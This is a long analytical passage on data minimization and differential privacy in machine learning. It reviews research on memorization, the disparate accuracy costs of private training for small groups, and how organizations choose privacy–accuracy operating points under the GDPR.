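A minimizer that keeps the most informative records cannot rely on the formula. When people have different chances of selection, q is the highest of those chances. If a rule always keeps patients with rare symptoms, q is 1 and the guarantee does not improve. One patient's record may also affect which other records the rule keeps, so removing that patient can change many records in the sample.

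*Controlling Privacy Loss in Survey Sampling* (Bun, Drechsler and colleagues, 2020) proved that sampling can even weaken the privacy guarantee. Suppose a survey samples people from each region in proportion to its population and rounds the sample sizes to whole numbers. One extra resident can change the sample sizes in several regions. In the worst case, this multiplies ε by the number of regions.

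Random selection of whole groups rarely helps either. Suppose a hospital has one ward with 200 patients and another with 20, picks one at random, and publishes a noisy patient count. A count near 200 reveals which ward it picked, so the sample is no longer secret. *The Complexities of Differential Privacy for Survey Data* (2024) reports that this kind of sampling gives negligible privacy amplification in practice, except when ε is small and the groups are very small.

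Fay and colleagues found conditions under which a useful sample can still be private. The selection rule must be fixed before anyone sees the data, each person's chance of selection must depend only on their own record, and the draws must be independent. Each selected record gets a weight of 1/q, where q is now that person's chance of selection, to stand in for similar people who were left out. A rarely selected record therefore has a large weight when it appears, so the people who affect the result most should have the highest chance of selection. On eight datasets, this method gave more accurate private clustering than uniform sampling with the same sample size and privacy guarantee.

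Selecting training data can reveal private records even if the model never trains on them. In *Curation Leaks*, Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues (2026) studied the case where a developer uses a small private dataset to choose similar public data, then trains only on the public data. One common method scores each public image by its similarity to the closest private image. An attacker who has a list of candidate private images can use the scores to work out which ones the developer used. Attacks also worked on the selected public data and on the final model, although the attack on the model required planting a few special images in the public data. Differentially private versions of the selection methods reduced the leakage.

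### What the guarantee costs language models

Differential privacy still reduces the accuracy of language models trained at a large scale. *VaultGemma* (VaultGemma Team, 2025) describes a Google model with one billion parameters, trained entirely with differential privacy at ε ≤ 2. The table compares its scores with those of two models trained without differential privacy.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
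|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions (ARC-Easy) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

The VaultGemma Team says the model performs similarly to non-private models from about five years earlier. Some of its gap with Gemma 3 probably comes from using Gemma 2's data and older training recipe, rather than from differential privacy.

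VaultGemma's guarantee protects each sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than each person, so someone whose details appear in many sequences has weaker protection than an ε of 2 suggests.

McKenna and colleagues trained models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at many noise levels to work out how much data and computing private models need. With 10²² arithmetic operations for training, the best private model has about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion without privacy. Assuming that each person contributes one sequence, they estimate that a private model with a billion parameters could need data from a billion people, even with a loose ε of about 10. VaultGemma's developers had a very large n because they protected sequences instead of people, and its 13 trillion training tokens make about 13 billion sequences.

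More computation cannot fully replace data from more people. McKenna and colleagues found that with data from 100 million people and ε = 1, performance stopped improving at around 10²⁰ operations. Further gains required data from more people or a weaker privacy guarantee.

Private training also makes models state more falsehoods, according to Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*. They fine-tuned an older model, GPT-J 6B, on Wikipedia articles written after its original training data ended. The model then wrote articles on the same topics, and software checked each claim against the originals. On AI topics, 37.7% of claims were correct after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. The figure before fine-tuning was 32.9%, so fine-tuning at ε = 8 produced no measurable improvement.

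VaultGemma had the same problem. On science topics, 39.5% of its claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3. GPT-2, which was too old to have been trained on the articles, scored 39.1%.

Ramesh and colleagues found that the noise spreads a model's predictions over more possible next words, including wrong ones. The private models often did better on a common measure of utility, how well a model predicts text on average, while getting more facts wrong. Sanchez, Lopez and colleagues (2025) point out in *FAIRPLAI* that average accuracy can also hide a larger loss for underrepresented groups.

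In another test, Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts for 15 passes. Without noise, it learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 13 or below, it learned none, not even those that appeared 60 times per pass. But the facts filled only 580 sentences per pass, and differential privacy works badly on small datasets, so the result applies more to fine-tuning on a few documents than to training on billions.

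### Is the risk large enough to justify the cost?

Domingo-Ferrer (2025) argues in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* that differential privacy may often be unnecessary. He says that it can reduce accuracy by ten percentage points or more at meaningful values of ε, and that attacks on trained models are less effective in practice than the research suggests. In his view, EU rules wrongly treat releasing a model as about as risky as releasing its training data.

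His case against membership inference rests on deniability. Suppose an attacker knows Clara's age, postcode and job, and discovers that a matching record was in the training data. If the data cover only part of the population, the record could belong to someone else with the same details. If they cover everyone, the attacker already knew Clara was included, and can learn her income for certain only if everyone with her details has a similar income. By this argument, smaller samples protect people better because they make denial more plausible.

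Domingo-Ferrer also considers reconstruction impractical in most cases. Finding a record with 64 bits of entropy by testing every possible record is as hard as guessing a random 64-bit key. Without the training data, an attacker also cannot check whether a reconstructed record is real. Attacks that recover records from gradients need access to the training process, which outsiders usually have only in federated learning.

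The deniability argument sets too high a standard, because an attacker can do harm without being certain. An employer who becomes 90% sure that an applicant has an illness may reject the applicant. Tobaben and colleagues also found that membership attacks tend to work better on models trained on less data, a drawback of smaller samples that Domingo-Ferrer does not weigh against deniability.

Deniability is weakest for people with unusual records, because few or no other people have matching records. Domingo-Ferrer acknowledges that unusual records are more sensitive and easier to detect. He quotes Carlini and colleagues' *The Secret Sharer* (2019) as finding that only differentially private training eliminated memorization, but he discounts this evidence, partly because the paper's planted test sequences were unusual. Using unusual sequences makes the test a poor guide to the average person's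 risk but a reasonable one for the people most exposed.

The search argument does not apply when a model can reproduce its training text. The VaultGemma Team gave several models 50 tokens from a training document and checked whether they correctly produced the next 50. Every non-private Gemma model had memorized some of the text, while the team detected no memorization in VaultGemma. But the team already had the documents to compare against, so the test does not refute Domingo-Ferrer's point that a real attacker may be unable to confirm a match.

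Domingo-Ferrer's argument is most convincing for a model trained once on a huge, varied dataset. He cites evidence that membership attacks barely beat guessing on language models trained this way, but accepts that fine-tuned models are far more vulnerable. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on a few thousand patients therefore has a stronger reason to use differential privacy. The hospital will also lose more accuracy than a larger organization would at the same ε, because it has fewer records to average out the noise.

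## Who loses most when data is reduced?

A model that loses one percentage point of accuracy may be slightly worse for everyone, or it may now fail every patient with a certain rare illness. An attacker with a low average success rate may still be almost certain about a few people. People with unusual records often fare worst in both accuracy and privacy.

### One patient with a rare diagnosis

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 training records, and only one patient, Elif, has porphyria, a rare disease that causes abdominal pain. A model trained without her record would give her a more common diagnosis. A model trained with it gets her right, but only because it has memorized her case. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defines the memorization of a label as the difference between the two:

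memorization = Pr[correct label when trained with the record] − Pr[correct label when trained without it]

If a model has a 95% chance of diagnosing Elif correctly when her record is in the training data and a 5% chance when it isn't, the memorization of her record is 0.9. This is a privacy risk because a correct diagnosis suggests that her record was in the training data.

When a model memorizes the diagnosis of a patient with an unusual case, future patients like her benefit. If one patient in 10,000 has the same kind of case, the model will diagnose about one more patient in 10,000 correctly. If only one in a million does, the gain is a hundred times smaller. The hospital can't tell from a single record how common such cases are.

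Feldman argues that a model must therefore memorize both types of case to be as accurate as possible. Suppose 10% of patients belong to 1,000 uncommon kinds, each covering one patient in 10,000. Another 10% belong to 100,000 very rare kinds, each covering one in a million. The table shows what to expect in 10,000 records, assuming the model is wrong about any of these kinds it hasn't memorized.

| Kind of case | Kinds that appear exactly once | Accuracy gained by memorizing them |
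|---|---|---|
| Uncommon | 368 | 3.7 points |
| Very rare | 990 | 0.1 points |

A model loses 3.8 percentage points of accuracy if it memorizes none of these 1,358 records. Memorizing all of them exposes 990 patients for almost no benefit, because nothing in the data distinguishes those patients from the other 368.

Feldman proved that the extra error is at least τ times the number of one-off records (those that are the only one of their kind in the data) that the model gets wrong, where τ is the expected frequency of a kind of case that has appeared once. In the hospital, τ is about 1 in 36,000. Feldman's own example has 50,000 records and 50,000 kinds of case, and the k-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/k. About 17% of the records are one-offs, and a model that doesn't fit them loses about seven percentage points of accuracy.

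The argument assumes that each label covers many distinct kinds of case. *Long-Tail Theory under Gaussian Mixtures* (2023) points out that if each label covers a single group with some noise, a model can reach the best accuracy without memorizing rare examples.

### Tests on photographs

Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the argument in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. They trained 4,000 networks, each on a random 70% sample of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They then compared the networks trained on a given photograph with those trained without it. This avoided retraining a network without each example in turn, which would have taken millions of runs.

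Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in which a memorized training photograph raised accuracy on a test photograph of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. The pairs involved 888 of the 10,000 test photographs, and 774 of these each depended on a single training photograph. They then deleted the training photographs in the pairs, at most 2% of the data, and retrained the network.

| Test photographs | Accuracy with all the data | Accuracy after the deletion |
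|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 76.1% | 73.5% |
| The 888 in the pairs | 72.1% | 45.4% |

A large drop on the 888 was to be expected, since Feldman and Zhang had picked them for their dependence on the deleted photographs. But these 888 also account for nearly all of the overall loss, so the deletion hardly affected accuracy on the rest. Some of the pairs were near-duplicates, which exaggerate the benefit of memorizing, though Feldman and Zhang found that most were merely similar.

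*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test the theory on language tasks. A later survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), counts the results as support, but warns that memorization can lower accuracy when many labels are wrong. Memorized details may also help a model handle new combinations of them, which Zhou, Ma and Ge proved for a simple linear model in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025). For example, a hospital's model might correctly assess a patient with two rare conditions even if each condition appeared only once in its training data, in different people.

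Results from newer experiments are less consistent. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, suppressed memorization without deleting any data. They gave every training image a random extra label and penalized the network whenever an added layer could predict that label from the network's representation of the image. This lowered test accuracy on CIFAR-100 but raised accuracy on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, by 1.5 points to 68.5%.

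Feldman and Zhang had found that deleting the most memorized 32% of ImageNet lowered accuracy by about 3.4 points, while deleting the same number of images at random lowered it by 2.6. Both results can be right, because deleting a photograph removes everything a network could learn from it, not only its memorized label. Becker and colleagues suggest that memorization helps mainly when a dataset has too few examples of some kinds of cases.

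### Recommender users who lost more than the average

When Biega and colleagues withheld most of a person's film ratings, the average error rose only slightly and the spread of errors across users stayed about the same. Predictions still became much less accurate for some individuals. For example, three users' errors might be 0.7, 0.9 and 1.1 stars with full histories, and 1.1, 0.9 and 0.8 with short ones. The average rises by only 0.03 stars, but the first user's error rises by 0.4.

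The researchers could not predict well who would lose. They tried six characteristics, including how many films a person had rated and how similar the person was to other users. With three ratings visible, these characteristics explained at most 10% of the variation in losses for the nearest-neighbour method and 40% for matrix factorization. The 40% came from a test in which the system was given only each person's favourites. Harsh raters did worse in that test, probably because they gave their favourite films the scores that other people give to mediocre ones.

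Biega and colleagues report that users with lower errors on their full histories tended to lose more when data was minimized. They nevertheless conclude that minimization most harms users whom the system already serves badly. Part of the trend may be due to chance, because a user whose error was low by luck will usually have a higher error in a second test.

### Why private training costs small groups more

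Differentially private training limits how much a model can memorize, so by Feldman's argument, groups with few records should lose more accuracy. He calculated this loss for three groups with memorization capped at 0.5.

| Records in the group | Kinds of case | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 5,000 | 1.5 points |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 3.5 points |
| 50,000 | 25,000 | 3.1 points |

A varied group can therefore lose about as much as a small one.

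Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, trained models to recognize handwritten digits after cutting the number of 8s in the training data from 5,851 to 500 and keeping all the other digits. The model trained without differential privacy recognized 97% of 8s and 99% of 2s. The model trained with it, at an ε of about 6, recognized 77% of 8s and 98% of 2s. If 8s were as rare among new digits as in the training data, the 20-point loss on 8s would lower overall accuracy by less than 0.2 points.

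Clipping gradients and adding noise both contributed to the lower accuracy on 8s. Early in training, the average gradient for 8s was at least four times as long as for the other digits, and clipping removed most of this extra influence. A batch of 256 digits also contained only two or three 8s, too few to average out the noise. Clipping without noise still gave 93% accuracy on 8s, so most of the loss came from combining the two.

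Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found the same pattern for tweets in African-American English and for darker-skinned faces, which had 500 photographs against 29,500 of lighter-skinned faces. The tweet result is weaker evidence because the researchers had given most tweets an emoji that hinted at the answer. Group size was not the only factor, since the private model recognized reptiles well even though they were fairly rare in a set of wildlife photographs.

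Zhang, Xie and colleagues have since proved for a small two-layer network that differentially private training leaves a much larger error on atypical examples than on the data as a whole (*Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data*, 2026).

### Attackers who choose their targets

An attack's average score includes people for whom the attacker can only guess. Suppose 900 patients have reduced records that are equally common among smokers and non-smokers, while another 100 share a reduced record and 98 of them smoke. An attacker who guesses whether each of the 1,000 patients smokes will be right about 55% of the time, even though the guesses for the group of 100 can be 98% accurate.

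Staab and colleagues (2023) tested such an attacker on census records reduced by AdvTrain, their minimizer that trains against a simulated attacker. As the attacker became more selective, its error fell markedly, and results were similar for other minimizers. They conclude that measuring only the average attack underestimates the risk.

They also counted how many people shared the rarest reduced record when their decision-tree method, PAT, reduced 223,531 employment records.

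| Maximum leaves | Weight on privacy (α) | People sharing the rarest record | Records that rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | about 52,000 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.3 | about 1,900 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.3 | 1 | 44 |
| 20 | 0 | 1 | 120 |
| 20 | 0.8 | 1 | 10 |

With 20 leaves and α = 0.3, 44 people, or about one in 5,000, had a reduced record that nobody else shared. That is too few to change an average. Raising α to 0.8 cut the number to 10, although the forms for both values had 33 answer options. But PAT's privacy score doesn't account for how many people give the same answers, so no value of α guarantees that nobody has a unique record.

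Domingo-Ferrer's deniability argument applies here because the survey covered only some Californians, but deniability gives little protection to someone whose neighbour knows they took part.

### Deleting unusual records or typical ones

If the hospital deletes Elif's record, someone who later steals the data cannot find her in it, and the model cannot reveal her diagnosis. But the deletion harms future patients with porphyria, whom the model will now misdiagnose. The hospital may not notice. If it also removes rare cases from its test data, measured accuracy could rise while the model gets worse for these patients.

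Deleting typical records has the opposite effect. Accuracy barely changes because many similar records remain, but the people left in the data are the easiest to recognize. In the earlier example, 1,358 of the 10,000 patients were each the only one of their kind. If the hospital deletes 8,000 of the others, these patients' share rises from 14% to 68%. Someone who steals the reduced data gets far fewer records, but still gets those of all 1,358 distinctive patients.

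Deleting records at random can make more people distinctive. If five patients have identical reduced records and the hospital keeps each patient with a probability of 20%, there is a 41% chance that exactly one remains and is therefore unique in the data.

Whether unusual people are the most exposed depends on the kind of model. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) reports that image generators memorize typical images before rare ones, so stopping training early would protect the rare images first.

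### Remedies and what they cost

An organization can set a minimum group size. Under k-anonymity, an older standard for publishing data, every reduced record must match at least k − 1 others. One way to do this is to ask everyone coarser questions. In the employment data, going from 20 leaves to 4 raised the smallest group from one person to about 1,900, but a tree with 4 leaves also gives the classifier much less information. Deleting the 44 unique records instead would hardly affect average accuracy, but the next applicant with the same unusual answers would be unique again.

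A minimum group size also fails when everyone in a group shares the sensitive fact, as when Clara and David were both ill. Staab and colleagues suggest that a minimum group size could help to prove a limit on an attacker's success, but they leave this to future work.

A service can also set its accuracy limit for each person instead of for the average. Biega and colleagues defined both versions and found that the service could withhold less data under the per-person limit, because a quota that applies to everyone has to suit the user who loses the most accuracy. Individual quotas, like those Leysen and colleagues used, don't have to suit that user, but they require people with complex tastes to provide more data than others.

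In private training, the usual fix for a small group's low accuracy is to count its records several times. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov warn that this breaks the privacy guarantee, because a record counted ten times can have ten times the influence the noise was meant to hide. Feldman suggests giving groups different privacy settings, which would improve accuracy for a small group but weaken its members' privacy protection. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) looks for a training method that spreads the loss of accuracy more evenly across groups.

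The remaining option is to collect more data from small groups. Biega and colleagues note that the GDPR's data minimization rule may call for this, because it requires data to be "adequate" as well as limited. More records can also reduce what a model has to memorize about each person. According to *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025), predicting a rare kind of case from very few records can require memorizing almost every detail of them. With more records, the model can keep just the most informative details. Each patient with porphyria would be safer from an attack on the model, but not from theft of the stored records.

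## How is an operating point chosen?

A minimizer can produce dozens of reduced forms of the same data, and a hospital, for example, has to choose one to use. The system's operating point is the combination of accuracy and privacy risk that results from this choice. Measurements can rule out bad forms, but the hospital still needs a rule for choosing among the good ones, and different rules can lead to different choices from the same measurements.

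### Five forms and three rules

Suppose a hospital has tested five forms. Attacker's success is the share of patients for whom an attacker correctly infers a sensitive attribute.

| Form | Accuracy | Attacker's success |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| D | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| E | 0.84 | 0.50 |

B dominates E because it is both more accurate and safer, so the hospital has no reason to use E. The other four make up the Pareto frontier. Switching between any two of them improves either accuracy or safety and worsens the other.

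| Rule | Form chosen |
|---|---|
| Require accuracy of at least 0.85, then minimize risk | C |
| Cap risk at 0.45, then maximize accuracy | B |
| Maximize accuracy − λ · risk, with λ = 0.02 | A |
| The same, with λ = 0.1 | B |
| The same, with λ = 1 | D |

The weight λ sets how much accuracy the hospital will give up for privacy. At λ = 0.1, it will give up one percentage point of accuracy to lower the attacker's success by ten. C is on the frontier, but no value of λ selects it, as with the medium form in the earlier example.

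B is the bend in the curve. Moving from A to B lowers accuracy by one point and the attacker's success by 35 points. Moving from B to C lowers accuracy by four points and the attacker's success by only five.

### Necessity and proportionality

In an appendix to their survey, Staab and colleagues relate the legal principles of necessity and proportionality to this choice. They interpret necessity as finding the smallest set of attributes or records that reaches an acceptable level of utility. This resembles the first rule in the table, which sets a required accuracy and then minimizes exposure. Under proportionality, each increase in exposure should bring a meaningful gain in utility. A hospital that uses A instead of B would have to show that one extra point of accuracy justifies 35 extra points of attacker success.

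Necessity alone does little to restrain an organization that sets its own accuracy requirement. If the hospital requires an accuracy of 0.85, it must use C. If it requires 0.89, it may use B, and if it requires 0.90, it may use A, because no other form is accurate enough. Proportionality would still count against A. A third principle, accountability, makes such a requirement easier to challenge, because the organization has to document why it collects the data and which attackers it considered.

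California's privacy law requires data collection to be "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to its purpose. The GDPR's data minimization rule mentions necessity but not proportionality, so people can dispute whether an organization may weigh accuracy against privacy at all.

### Does the law allow a continuous tradeoff?

On a strict reading of the GDPR, an organization may not collect people's citizenship to make a model slightly better if the model can do its job without that information. Aslam and colleagues describe the GDPR as limiting personal data to what is "strictly necessary", although the word "strictly" does not appear in Article 5(1)(c). This reading also fits the childcare benefit case, in which the Dutch regulator asked whether a less intrusive means would have served the same goal.

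Staab and colleagues say the tradeoff is "more continuous" in practice than in the law's strict wording. A purpose such as predicting a disease has no natural cutoff for sufficient accuracy.

The strict reading therefore also requires someone to choose a point on the curve, by deciding how much accuracy is enough. The two readings differ in how they treat accuracy above that level. If 0.85 is enough, the strict reading requires C, regardless of B's four extra points of accuracy. The continuous reading would allow B if those four points justify five more points of attacker success.

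The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, set out a three-step test in Opinion 28/2024 for AI developers who rely on "legitimate interests" as their legal basis. The developer must have a legitimate interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and people's rights must not outweigh it. Because necessity is tested before the interest is weighed against people's rights, a strong interest cannot justify using data the developer doesn't need. The opinion sets no minimum accuracy or maximum attack success, so developers and regulators still have to judge each case.

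The EU is also considering changes to the GDPR itself, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes the package as an attempt to cut companies' compliance costs. On 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that the member states had agreed their negotiating position. According to *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (White, 2026), they want to keep the current definition of personal data and streamline AI training.

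Supporters and critics disagree about how this would affect privacy. In The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026), the Irish minister Helen McEntee says the agreement simplifies the rules while "maintaining high standards for data privacy". Rudl sums it up in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) as more AI training and less data protection. In *KI*, the campaign group noyb objects to a leaked proposal from the Irish presidency of the Council and accuses the presidency of putting AI companies' profits above fundamental rights.

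The Council still has to reach agreement with the European Parliament. Members of the Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a site that scores them on privacy. The existing rule applies until a new law takes effect. Even if the final law makes it easier to train on personal data, developers would still have to decide how much gain in accuracy justifies using another attribute.

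### The bend in the employment data

An organization without a fixed accuracy target can look for a bend in its own tradeoff curve, as Staab and colleagues suggested in 2023. Most of the minimizers they tested had one. On the employment data, they ran PAT, their decision-tree minimizer, at many settings. As the forms became more detailed, the classifier's error fell to about 0.2 while the attacker's error barely changed. After that, each improvement in the classifier lowered the attacker's error much more, so a designer who follows the bend would stop near 0.2.

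The same method works for a single attribute. On the income data, Staab and colleagues suggest stopping at a classifier error of about 0.18 if the main concern is hiding people's place of birth, because more detailed forms of the data make birthplace much easier to infer.

A sharp corner is easy to find, but the point where a smooth curve appears to bend most depends on the scale of the axes. Suppose an attacker's advantage over guessing, in percentage points, equals 100 divided by the number of accuracy points the hospital gives up. With the same scale on both axes, the curve bends most sharply at 10 points of lost accuracy and an advantage of 10. If the designer shrinks the risk axis to a quarter of its height, the sharpest bend moves to 5 points of lost accuracy and an advantage of 20.

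Choosing the operating point at a bend in the curve also ignores how much accuracy the task requires. An error rate of 0.2 may be acceptable in an employment survey but dangerous in a cancer test.

### A "sweet spot" for surveillance video

Aslam and colleagues used more formal rules to choose among edits to surveillance video. Their software learns what normal footage looks like and then detects unusual events. They scored detection by the area under the curve, on a scale where guessing gives 50. The attribute inference score measures how well an attacker infers attributes from the data, so a higher score means more leakage. The table shows some of their results, with detection measured on the CUHK Avenue dataset.

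| Video the software receives | Detection score | Attribute inference score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.0 | 70.2 |
| Every fifth frame | 77.1 | 69.0 |
| People blurred | 75.6 | 62.4 |
| Every fifth frame, people blurred | 73.9 | 61.4 |
| People masked | 68.4 | 59.1 |
| Every tenth frame, people masked | 62.2 | 56.9 |
| Background removed | 50.6 | 68.2 |

Removing the background is clearly a bad choice, because it brings detection close to guessing and still leaks more than blurring. To choose among the better options, Aslam and colleagues first rescaled the detection score and two leakage scores to run from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). One rule picks the option closest to the ideal point, where all three equal 1:

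distance = √( (1 − detection)² + (1 − first privacy score)² + (1 − second privacy score)² )

Another rule takes a weighted sum of the three scores, and a third caps leakage and then maximizes detection. Aslam and colleagues report that all three rules select what they call the "sweet spot", which is keeping every fifth frame and blurring the people in it.

There is little evidence for that exact setting. If only frontier options set the scales, the distances for blurring with and without dropped frames are 0.555 and 0.557, nearly a tie. The third rule is just as sensitive. Among the options in the paper's main table, capping the attribute score at 60 selects masking, at 62 the sweet spot, and at 63 blurring alone. The paper reports neither the caps nor the weights behind its choice.

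Adding an option that nobody would use can also change which form the distance rule selects. Among the hospital's forms, it selects B. If the hospital also tests a form with an accuracy of 0.50 and an attacker success of 0.25, the accuracy scale widens, so the accuracy differences between the other forms count for less and the rule selects D.

The chosen setting also lowers detection by 9 points, more than a quarter of the original system's advantage over guessing. The privacy gain is uncertain because Aslam and colleagues do not report how well an attacker could score by guessing. They also measured leakage on a separate set of 515 action videos, since the surveillance datasets have no labels for private attributes. People may be easier or harder to recognize in real surveillance footage.

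### The least revealing message

The search in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* applies the accuracy-first rule to one chatbot message at a time. For open-ended messages, GPT-4o judges whether the answer is still good enough. For medical and legal exam questions, the chatbot must choose the correct answer five times in a row. The table shows the share of personal details the search could delete for six of the nine models tested.

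| Model that answers | Open-ended messages | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 97.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.6% | 98.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.8% | 97.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.9% | 91.7% |
| Exaone Deep 32B | 60.4% | 75.0% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 19.3% | 32.1% |

More capable models generally needed fewer details, although Exaone needed more than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. The exam results cover only questions that all nine models could answer reliably with the full text, so they don't show how much detail harder questions need.

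Other language models then tried to recover the missing details from the shortened messages. Deleting a detail was safer than making it vaguer, since the models recovered 3% to 8% of the deleted details, depending on the dataset, and 6% to 15% of those the search had made vaguer.

These results cover only the use of a finished model, so they do not show how many people's data a developer needs to build GPT-5. Staab and colleagues point out that a more powerful model may need less data from each user but can also leak more of its training data. A user who switches to a stronger model may therefore reveal less in each message, while the people whose data trained it face a higher risk.

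A smaller model may still be the more private choice because it can run on the user's own device. Sending it a message with every detail intact may reveal nothing to a company, while even a heavily shortened message to GPT-5 leaves the device.

### Putting a price on privacy

All of these searches depend on a limit or weight that someone has chosen. In *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices* (2018; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2019), Abowd and Schmutte proposed deriving the weight from what people value. They studied statistical agencies that publish figures with differential privacy, and measured privacy loss by ε and accuracy by the expected squared error from the added noise.

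When an agency raises ε slightly, people lose some privacy, and the agency's methods determine how much accuracy it gains. The agency should raise ε if this gain is larger than the gain people would require in return for the lost privacy, and lower ε if it is smaller. The optimum is where the two gains are equal.

Abowd and Schmutte treat both accuracy and privacy as public goods, because everyone gets the same statistics and the same privacy guarantee. The agency therefore has to add up the benefits and harms for the whole population, including people who never use the statistics.

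They illustrate this with federal funding for American schools, which depends on the number of disadvantaged children in each district. Adding noise to the counts protects the children but sends some money to the wrong districts. In their model, the agency minimizes

η · n · k · ε + 2 · m · c² / ε²

The first term is the cost of lost privacy and the second is the cost of misplaced money. Here n is the number of school-age children (46 million), k is the harm to each child per unit of ε, m is the number of districts (13,000), and c² is the average squared spending per pupil (20 million). The weight η says how much privacy counts relative to accuracy. The total is lowest when

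ε³ = 4 · m · c² / (η · n · k)

For k, Abowd and Schmutte used $1,400, roughly the average loss to a victim of identity theft.

| Choice | ε | Typical funding error per district | Error per student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights (η = 1) | 2.52 | $2,509 | $0.70 |
| More weight on accuracy (η = 0.15) | 4.74 | $1,334 | $0.38 |
| A stricter guarantee, of the kind privacy advocates prefer | 0.1 | $63,000 | $18 |

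The example shows concretely what a strict guarantee costs, but its optimal ε depends on the unit of currency. The formula adds a privacy cost in dollars to a funding cost in squared dollars, so "equal weights" has no fixed meaning. If Abowd and Schmutte had counted in cents, k would be 100 times as large, c² would be 10,000 times as large, and the optimal ε would be 11.7 instead of 2.52. A planner could adjust η to compensate, but would first have to know how many squared dollars of misplaced funding are as bad as one dollar of harm to a child.

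The model also assumes that harm rises in proportion to ε. Abowd and Schmutte derive this from a worst-case harm proportional to e^ε − 1, which is close to ε only when ε is small. At ε = 2.52, e^ε − 1 is about 4.5 times as large as ε. Using e^ε − 1 in the model lowers the optimum in the first row to about 1.5.

The value of k is another weak point. The $1,400 figure may be far too high, because a noisy count of disadvantaged children does not give a thief enough information to steal an identity, or far too low for a child whose family would suffer serious harm from exposure. Abowd and Schmutte present the figure as a reference point and say that better choices require research into how much people value privacy and accuracy.

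A reviewer at the US Census Bureau raised a different objection, that the real privacy loss may fall mainly on a small group of people with unusual records, so a single ε for everyone may measure the wrong thing. Abowd and Schmutte reply that every record is unique in every statistical database they know of. This is a good reason to give everyone the same guarantee, but it doesn't show that a weak guarantee harms everyone equally, and the model's optimum depends only on the average harm.

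### What "optimal" depends on

An operating point is optimal only against a particular attacker. Since a measured attack gives only a lower bound on risk, a better attack can change the choice. Suppose a new attacker succeeds 75% of the time against form B and 42% against C, and does no better than before against A and D. A risk cap of 0.45 now selects C instead of B, and the bend also moves to C. With λ = 0.1, however, the hospital switches from B to A, the riskiest form, because B no longer offers much protection and C's protection does not justify losing five points of accuracy.

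The frontier also contains only options that someone has tried. If the hospital finds a form with an accuracy of 0.90 and an attacker success of 0.43, both A and B drop off the frontier. Similarly, in the prompting study, some language models asked to shorten messages without a search occasionally hid more than the version the search had identified as minimal, and still got a useful answer.

Sometimes an agency can find a better option by changing the stage at which it protects the data, rather than only adjusting the noise in its existing process. Abowd and Schmutte describe how the Census Bureau protects detailed business statistics before another agency uses them to calculate the US national accounts. They argue that the agencies could share the confidential figures and protect only the finished accounts, which would improve both accuracy and privacy.

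The best choice also depends on whose costs the hospital counts. Suppose each point of accuracy is worth 10,000 euros to the hospital. Each point of attacker success costs the hospital 100 euros in expected fines and lost business, and costs its patients 2,000 euros in expected harm. If the hospital counts only its own costs, λ is 0.01 and it chooses A. If it also counts its patients' costs, λ is 0.21 and it chooses B.
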